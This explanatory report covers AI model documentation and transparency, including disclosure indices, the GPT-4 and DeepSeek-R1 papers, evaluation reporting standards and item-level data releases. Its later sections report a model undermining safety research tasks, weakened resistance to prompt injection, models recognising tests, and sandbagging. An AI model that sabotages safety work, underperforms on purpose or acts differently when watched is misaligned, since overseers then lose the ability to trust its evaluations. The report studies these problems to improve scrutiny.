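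Companies that write their own reports have an advantage, because they can include facts that nobody outside could have found. But companies willing to write a report are probably also more open. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, so some of the gap remains even where writing the report gives no advantage. IBM, Writer and AI21 also raise the first group's average a lot. The other four companies in that group average 36.5 overall, and Anthropic, which only commented on a report the researchers drafted, scored higher than all four.

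Facts that a company once published and then dropped are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that training its flagship model took 6 × 10^23 operations, used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted 2 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 flagship and instead referred to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. The carbon estimate was too wide to be much use, but the computing figure showed that the model was far below the frontier threshold. AI21 also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider.

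Some apparent regressions are less clear. Meta once disclosed that it used 16,000 chips, but in 2025 it instead gave the total time, 7.38 million chip-hours. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss, but the total time is more useful for estimating the model's cost. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, partly because its flagship was no longer an open-weight model.

### Open weights without an informative report

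The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed-weight flagships averaged 35. But a lab that releases its model's weights is not always open about how it built the model. The open-weight average is higher only because of IBM and AI21, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the most influential open-weight models in the world, average 30, less than the closed-weight companies.

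DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned 75% of the points for disclosing basic facts about the model itself. A downloader could work out some of these facts from the files anyway, including the number of weights and their arrangement. The three companies earned between 17% and 33% for disclosing how they acquired their data, which nobody can determine from the weights. Developers of fully open models avoid this problem by releasing the data as well. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

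### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data before a final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It did not disclose the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built or the details of the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons. When the Index assessed GPT-4 the following year, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) quoted this passage to justify a zero for data size.

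The most informative part about training explains how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance. It trained small models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the amount of computing, and c is the error that would remain however much computing the lab used. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But OpenAI did not give the values of a, b and c, and it scaled the computing axis of its graph so that GPT-4's total equals 1. Readers can therefore see that the prediction worked, but they cannot tell how much computing went into the model or use the curve to predict anything else.

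OpenAI was more open about its mistakes in testing. It reported that it had accidentally trained GPT-4 on parts of the BIG-bench benchmark, and so left BIG-bench out of its results. It had also recorded predictions of how well GPT-4 would write code before training finished, and reported that the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

### The DeepSeek-R1 paper

DeepSeek published the first version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The *Nature* version followed in September, and DeepSeek posted a revised preprint in January 2026. The versions differ, so anyone quoting the paper should note which one they used.

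The main method is simple enough to explain with an example. DeepSeek gave the model questions with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and the program gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. DeepSeek then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

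A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the model gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, all its answers score zero and it learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

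This method alone produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well but mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be easier to read. After a round of reinforcement learning, it used the resulting model to generate reasoning examples, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the base model on this larger set and finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

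*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also has a section on what went wrong, which could save other labs a lot of money. Grading each step of the reasoning, instead of the final answer, brought too little benefit for the extra computing. DeepSeek also tried searching through possible answers the way the program AlphaGo searches through moves in Go. This was hard to scale up because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and because it was difficult to train a model to guide each step of the search. Early trials on two smaller models brought no real improvement. When DeepSeek used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, R1's scores from that judge went up while its coding got worse.

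### What peer review added, and what it left out

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American reports that, in response to the referees, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used, added information on safety and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. The supplement gave the cost of training R1 for the first time.

After R1's release, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When the referees asked about this, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that contained answers generated by them. DeepSeek also reported an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released shortly before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from that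 model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

This is good evidence that the method works without copied reasoning, but it does not show what DeepSeek used to train R1. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

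DeepSeek still did not publish the training data. It described the base model's data as "plain web pages and e-books", without listing the websites or explaining where the books came from. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Index's item-by-item assessment, gave the company zero for disclosure of its public datasets, the name of its crawler, its licensed data and the treatment of its data workers. DeepSeek published the exact wording of several prompts it gave its models, but did not disclose what it paid the people who rewrote the reasoning.

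Peer review did not catch every error either. A supplementary table lists 17,000 coding prompts for algorithm problems and bug fixes combined, but the text lists 17,000 for algorithm problems alone and another 8,000 for bug fixes.

Other labs can learn far more from the R1 paper than from the GPT-4 report, but neither document shows a novelist whether the model was trained on her books.

### Are the reasons for secrecy any good?

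Labs still often cite competition and safety, the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding details about GPT-4. For each of 27 indicators, Anthropic told the Index that it was withholding proprietary information to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons on several indicators. Labs may also withhold information because they fear copyright suits and copying by rivals. Each of these reasons justifies some secrecy, but labs tend to withhold more than the reasons justify.

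Competition is a good reason to keep a training method secret, because rivals can gain a lot from a paper like the one on R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in a *Nature* news story reprinted by Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work so far in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models. Google declined to give its computing total because rivals could combine it with the number of weights and a summary of the data to work out more of its approach. The calculation that gave 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's base model shows that the concern is real. But a lab could publish a range, or state whether the total is above 10^26, which would answer the legal question and give rivals very little. IBM and Writer published their full totals, though they have less to lose because neither is racing to build the most capable model.

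Wan and colleagues suggest that litigation discourages labs from describing their data, although the explanations they quote from Google and Anthropic don't mention copyright suits. The suggestion is plausible given the sums involved, since Anthropic settled one suit for $1.5 billion. The risk of being sued would explain why a lab might not want to list the books and news sites it copied. From the public's point of view it is a poor excuse, because the lab is withholding information from people who may have a claim against it. It also doesn't explain why so few companies name the publishers they have paid for licences. Confidentiality clauses might explain that, but a company could still disclose that it has them.

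Copying by rivals often means distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on R1's answers, and it then solved 72.6% of the problems in the same school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead solved 47%. A rival can distil a model from its answers without seeing its technical report. The risk of distillation could therefore justify hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from users, but not withholding the size of its training data or the amount of electricity it used.

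Google cites security as a reason not to disclose its data sources, arguing that attackers who knew them could plant harmful material in them. That is a fair reason not to publish a list of the exact sites the lab will crawl next, but knowing the mix of languages in the data would be of little help to an attacker. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, which they might have been expected to hide, in enough detail to earn the point. They included Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions.

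OpenAI's safety argument was that, if powerful models are dangerous, a detailed description of how GPT-4 was built could help more people build them. This is a serious argument, but withholding those details also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the model is. To address this, OpenAI planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to balance the two concerns.

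None of this explains why a lab would leave out energy use or pay. Google says it doesn't report environmental effects because the industry has no standard method. Meta had the same problem but published two figures, with the method for each. A lab could also disclose the wages of the people who write and grade its data, the countries they work in and the protections they have without revealing its training method.

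## Reporting an evaluation so that outsiders can judge it

Labs usually write far more about how they tested a model than about how they trained it. But test scores are easy to misread, and a long card can still lack the details that would make sense of them. Suppose a lab publishes this entry:

> The model scored 72% on a 100-question multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, below the expert baseline of 75%. We conclude that it cannot give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon.

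The entry is invented, though some labs have published less. A reader can check what is missing from it against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. They also wrote a sample of good reporting for each criterion, using imaginary tests and results.

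### The risk and the test

The entry mentions "someone making a biological weapon" but doesn't specify who. A useful threat model describes the kind of person, the kind of weapon and the obstacle that the AI model might remove. One of STREAM's samples describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Many such groups would probably fail for lack of laboratory technique, so a model that scored like a virologist on troubleshooting would be worrying. The same score would matter much less for a government laboratory that already employs virologists.

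The question format also affects what 72% means. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 63 out of 100 and guesses the other 37 will get about 72 right. Written answers are harder to guess. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but readers could not compare o3's score with older ones. STREAM asks labs to explain such changes and to publish a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out and a note on whether the question is typical.

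An error in the answer key can lower a good model's score, so a lab should state the key writers' qualifications and whether anyone else checked the key. For written answers, readers also need to know who marked them, whether the markers knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. Some labs use another model as the marker, which is cheap, but models can favour answers from their own family, so the lab should have human experts mark a sample too. In STREAM's imaginary test, three microbiologists re-mark 192 of 1,920 answers.

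### The effort put into the test

A lab may have tested an early version of the model, or one without safeguards. Readers need to know which version the lab tested and how that version's abilities differ from those of the released model.

Outsiders also need to know about elicitation, which is how a lab uses prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training to get a model's best performance. In STREAM's imaginary example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. With that software, more computing and the best of five answers to each question, it averages 63.7%. Experts average 62%, so the lab could truthfully report that its model did worse or better than them, depending on which score it used.

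Scoring a model on the best of five answers is generous, because the lab uses the answer key to choose. An attacker without the key might not be able to tell the right answer from four wrong ones. But scoring a single attempt is too strict if the attacker can check answers some other way. If the model card gives both scores, readers can decide which is closer to the threat they have in mind.

### The human baseline and the margin of error

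The entry compares the model with "experts" but leaves out how many there were, what they specialised in and how hard they tried. STREAM's imaginary baseline comes from 15 people with doctorates in relevant fields. They have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI, and they earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. If they were bored and rushed, they would score lower and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

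Even with a good baseline, 100 questions are too few to separate 72% from 75%. The usual approximation for the margin of error is:

standard error = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.045

95% interval = 0.72 ± 1.96 × 0.045 ≈ 0.63 to 0.81

If the questions are a fair sample of those the lab could have asked, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. The result therefore cannot show whether the model is above or below the baseline. To rule out expert-level ability, a lab needs the top of the interval, not just the score, to be below 75%. With a score of 72%, that would take about 860 questions.

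This treats 75% as exact, but the experts' average has a margin of error too. In STREAM's samples, the model's interval under standard conditions runs from 42.1% to 52.5% and the experts' from 51.7% to 72.3%. Calculating the interval for the difference is a better way to compare them than checking whether these two intervals overlap. The gap between the averages is 14.7 points, and combining the two margins gives √(5.2² + 10.3²), or about 11.5. The experts' lead is therefore between about 3 and 26 points, so they are probably better even though the intervals overlap.

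Running the same 100 questions ten times shows how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not how much its score would vary with different questions. A model card should state the number of runs and whether the confidence interval covers variation between runs, between questions, or both.

### The threshold and the conclusion

The lab seems to have used 75% as its threshold for danger, but it may have chosen that number after seeing the score. STREAM asks labs to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they decided this in advance. In one sample, the lab tells an outside party beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would only lead to more tests. This makes sense because answering multiple-choice questions is easier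 than helping with real laboratory work. A model that fails the questions will probably be unable to help in a laboratory, but a model that passes may still be no help there.

The conclusion should rest on all the tests together, and the lab should explain how much each one counted. It should also describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion, any serious disagreements among staff, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Some labs have allowed only days or even hours. STREAM also asks for a forecast of how much better the model will get over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it. A lab releasing the weights should add a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months.

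### How STREAM scores a report

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets 1 point for meeting the criterion in full or nearly so, 0.5 for meeting the minimum and 0 for anything less. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so only 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. The invented entry would score about 3.

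| Group of criteria | Number that apply | Points | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | 0 | Who might misuse the model, what each score would mean, a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 3 | 2 | Who wrote and checked the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | 0 | Model version, safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | 0.5 | Reason for the choice of statistic, margin of error, results under other conditions |
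| Human baseline | 3 | 0.5 | Who the experts were, the uncertainty in their score, their time and resources |
| Interpretation | 5 | 0 | Effect on the lab's decisions, what would have changed its mind, forecast, time for review, disagreements |

McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report must earn full marks on every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. They count only what is in the report itself, so a lab gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper. A lab may withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

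A high score means only that the lab described its tests well. A lab could get full marks for carefully describing a terrible test, although readers would then be able to see that the test was terrible. The standard also covers only benchmarks, so it does not fully apply to "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Those studies are often closer to the real threat, but participants must make a harmless substitute instead of a dangerous pathogen, and a lab with a release date can rarely wait months to see what novices learn.

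### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards include refusals trained into the model and filters around it. Testing a model without them shows what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. Testing the finished product, including with determined attacks, shows how hard the safeguards are to get past.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, showed why readers need both. They gave four models, all now obsolete, chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

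| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Judged only by its knowledge, o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o, and judged only by its refusals, it looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But someone who stole the weights of o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would learn more chemistry from o1. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions could only approximate a proper test of ability.

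Removing safeguards can also damage a model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, so a lab that tested only the latter would have underestimated what o1 could do. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

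### Did the results support the labs' safety claims?

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test results alongside claims that particular models lacked dangerous abilities. By June, critics were pointing out that the results mostly did not support the claims. Many of the scores were high, and the labs seldom explained why a model with a high score could still be safe.

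OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. The model scored close to the ceiling on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that o3 could not already do so. Google reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with people's. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which of them had determined its conclusion.

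The labs also seemed to be underestimating their models. Anthropic reported that one of its models scored 0.21 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic noted that the figures were not directly comparable but did not explain the gap. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

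The labs can reasonably argue that written tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a large project for weeks, so a model might outscore virologists on such a test and still be of little use to a terrorist. This may well have been true in 2025. But a lab that believes this can explain it in a few sentences and state what result would change its mind, which is most of what the critics wanted.

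The labs have since changed their argument for releasing models. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that it could not rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4, and gave it stronger protections than Sonnet 4. A late-2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, lists GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry under OpenAI's own framework. Once a lab assumes that a model is dangerous, its case for release depends on the safeguards instead of on low test scores. Readers therefore need to know who attacked the safeguards, for how long, by what methods and with what success. In STREAM's sample, the lab's own attackers spend 240 hours developing ways around the protections.

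Not every lab has made this change for every risk. Google still classed Gemini 2.5 Pro as below its warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model's documentation does include human and expert baselines, which answers one of the earlier complaints. Anthropic's September 2026 card relies on both arguments, citing the filters on Fable 5.1 and claiming that even Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare weapons experts. Anthropic published evidence for and against that claim, so readers have more information than they did in 2025.

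Readers can miss an unfavourable result even when a lab publishes it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks it was given. The model was also worse than before at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Simula considers this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows, because the findings appear under a reassuring headline. Its researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

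The sevenfold figure also shows why a card should give rates as well as ratios. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but only the second would make a model unusable.

Other developers publish too little about their tests for outsiders to assess them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta mentioned weapons tests of Llama 4 without giving results or methods. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reported no tests for weapons, hacking, automated AI research or scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of hidden goals).

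### Comparing one card with another

A buyer choosing between two models will want to compare their cards. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model and system cards and supporting material, about 476,000 words in total, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

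Length is only part of the difficulty. Labs also choose different tests, and even when two labs use the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or amounts of computing. The best models all score near the top on many older benchmarks, so labs switch to harder tests, which makes it difficult to compare a new model with its predecessor.

Published results usually lack some of the details needed to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources. At least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature" (which controls how random the answers are), was missing for 96.5% of them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the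 developers none.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for, which included its purpose and known limitations. These figures may be a little harsh, because some of the missing settings could be in an appendix that never reached the database, and the checklist includes items that hardly anyone publishes yet, such as a link to a preregistered plan. Even so, readers will seldom be able to repeat a test from the public record.

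Scores are also rarely checked. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold for 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but for 94 of the 181 groups of results (52%) in which different organisations had used the same measure.

Comparison is hardest for harms that labs do not have to test for. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They checked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They graded the detail on each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly), and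 developers averaged 0.77 while outsiders averaged 2.64.

The gap comes partly from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so the bias sample left out any outside study that didn't cover bias, while a developer's report that didn't cover it scored zero. The comparison shows that good outside studies exist, but not that outsiders are three times as diligent.

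Developers' average score for reporting environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, so labs evidently knew how to report it and stopped. Ten interviews with people at commercial and non-profit developers suggest why. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment. Another said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by regulation.

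Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the answers fit the pattern of the scores. Sensitive content, which can embarrass a company, got the most consistent coverage. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and Reuel and colleagues found almost nothing on the subject from outsiders. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't learn about working conditions, such as moderators' pay, by testing it.

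### Models that recognise tests

Better reporting would fix most of these problems, but it cannot stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This makes Mythos 5.2's good behaviour weaker evidence, just as a restaurant's clean kitchen is weaker evidence if the owner knew the inspector was coming, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A lab can compare the cases where the model voiced suspicion with those where it did not, but at a 96% rate of suspicion, only about 20 out of 500 tests would fall in the second group. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as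 high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those cases without mentioning it.

Test recognition, where a model detects that it is being tested, is a problem mostly for tests of behaviour. It can also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately does badly to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic has acknowledged in its documentation that test recognition can reduce confidence in a result, as Campsie and colleagues note. If a model card reports how often the model recognised the tests, readers can at least discount the results, although nobody yet knows by how much.

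### Error rates that other organisations can use

In November 2026, OpenAI published a card for a much narrower tool, a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. It can catch new abuse images, which platforms' existing method of comparing uploads with known images cannot. OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organisations.

Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a charity or social media company cannot simply collect some to test the tool and has to rely on the developer's figures. Until now, developers of such classifiers had not published such figures, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, is one of the co-authors.

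The card describes the training data, which matters because classifiers of this kind work in different ways. Some developers train on real abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that this combination can miss an image if the child's face is not visible. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

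Human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts in a test on images from real use, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. At that rate, a platform planning its staffing should expect about 280 false alarms for every 1,000 alerts. If abuse material is rarer among its uploads than in OpenAI's test, a larger share of the alerts will be false, even though the classifier works just as well.

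OpenAI also estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing system while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. That would spare reviewers a lot of distressing work. The card describes the trade-off between missed images and false alarms so that each organisation can choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but sends more harmless images to reviewers.

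The card's most uncomfortable figures are its results by race, a kind of breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018. The main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An organisation that knows this can add other checks instead of trusting a low score. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement. They suspect that rival classifiers have similar gaps, but their developers have published no cards, so outsiders can't tell.

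## Releasing the data behind the scores

A benchmark score combines hundreds or thousands of separate results. To calculate it, a lab has to record each question, the model's answer and the grade. Researchers call these records item-level data. Most labs publish only the score. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions argued that labs should release the item-level data too, unless law or ethics prevents it. The records already exist once a test is over, so a lab would only have to convert, check and upload the files.

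MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, offers a precedent for releasing the data behind scores. Developers had been reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave every model the same simple prompts and released all of them, along with the answers.

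| What the lab releases | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Whether the questions are clear, the key is right and the test measures what its name suggests |
| Exact prompts | Whether the model got hints or worked examples that other models did not |
| Settings and software version | Whether someone else can repeat the test |
| The model's answers | Whether a low score comes from mistakes, refusals or blank replies |
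| The grade for each answer | Whether the grader made errors, and whether one model's lead over another could be chance |
| Logs of agents using tools | Whether the agent did the task or looked up the solution |

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 825. B leads by 2.5 points, but another 1,000 questions might have favoured A. A reader who has only the totals must work out the uncertainty in each score and combine the two:

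standard error for A = √(0.800 × 0.200 / 1000) ≈ 0.0126

standard error for B = √(0.825 × 0.175 / 1000) ≈ 0.0120

standard error of the difference = √(0.0126² + 0.0120²) ≈ 0.0174

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0174 ≈ 0.034

B's lead is therefore 2.5 points, plus or minus 3.4, and A could still be the better model.

Now suppose the labs also publish which questions each model got right. Both models were right on 785 questions and wrong on 160, and those 945 questions do not help to separate them. Only B was right on 40, and only A on 15. Score each question +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise:

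average = (40 − 15) / 1000 = 0.025

variance = (40 + 15) / 1000 − 0.025² ≈ 0.05438

standard error = √(0.05438 / 1000) ≈ 0.00737

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.00737 ≈ 0.0144

The lead is still 2.5 points, but the margin of error is now 1.4, so B is very probably better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method, called paired comparison, whenever two models have answered the same questions.

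The wider margin applies if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, in which case only B would be right on about 165 questions and only A on about 140. But real models tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed this using answers that Stanford and Hugging Face had already released, and found that the overlap was greater among more accurate models.

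Still, a split of 40 to 15 is a favourable case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired comparison is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B, that would give a margin of about 2.5 points, as large as the lead, and a reader who had only the totals could not tell which case applied.

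Wang also found that the variation between a model's repeated answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. A lab can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points before their total scores show a real difference. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

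Item-level data can also show that a margin of error is too narrow. Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error tripled. Outsiders can make this correction only if they know which questions share a passage.

### One model, one test, two scores

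The testing software alone can change a score by many points. LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU with Stanford's HELM software and 48.8 with the LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the Harness, and users noticed that LLaMA's score was much lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains why the scores differ.

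The prompts differed slightly. The Harness added the word "Choices" and left out a line naming the subject. The scoring rules differed more:

- The test's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and picked the highest. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6.
- HELM made the model produce a letter. If it produced anything else, it got no credit.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and full text.

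No fixed correction would convert HELM scores into Harness scores. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower on the Harness than on HELM, but GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, rose from 25.6, about the level of guessing, to 33.3. Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA 65B by 6.6 points on HELM but led it by 3.9 on the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code.

Hugging Face could explain why the scores differed because all three programs were public and it could run the models itself. If a closed lab had produced one of the scores with private software, readers would have had no explanation for the difference.

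### The Every Eval Ever format

Released data are much more useful if everyone records them in the same way. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard format, with software that converts results into it and a public database to hold them. The format covers the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual items. One file describes each test run.

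| Field in the run file | What it records |
|---|---|
| `schema_version` | The version of the format |
| `evaluation_id` | An identifier for the run |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record |
| `source_metadata` | Who ran the test, whether they built the model, and whether the result comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard |
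| `eval_library` | The testing software and its version |
| `model_info` | The model, its developer, and the hosting service or local software that ran it |
| `evaluation_results` | A list of scores, with the details below for each |
| – `evaluation_result_id`, `evaluation_name` | An identifier for the score, and the name of the test |
| – `source_data` | Where the questions came from |
| – `evaluation_timestamp` | When this particular score was produced |
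| – `metric_config` | What the number measures, its range, and whether lower is better |
| – `score_details` | The score and its uncertainty |
| – `generation_config` | Temperature, maximum answer length, tools and similar settings |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | A link to the file of individual items |

The file of individual items has one line per question and repeats the version, run, score and test names so that a program can join the two files.

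| Field in the item file | What it records |
|---|---|
| `model_id` | The model that answered |
| `sample_id` | The question's number in the benchmark |
| `sample_hash` | A code calculated from the text of the question and its correct answer |
| `interaction_type` | Whether the item is a single question, a conversation or an agent's task |
| `input` | The prompt, the correct answer and any answer options |
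| `output` or `messages` | The model's answer, or the whole conversation with any use of tools |
| `answer_attribution` | How the software found the final answer in the model's reply |
| `evaluation` | The grade |
| `token_usage`, `performance` | The amount of text processed and the time taken |
| `error` | Refusals, timeouts and other failures |
| `metadata` | Anything else, such as the subject or difficulty |

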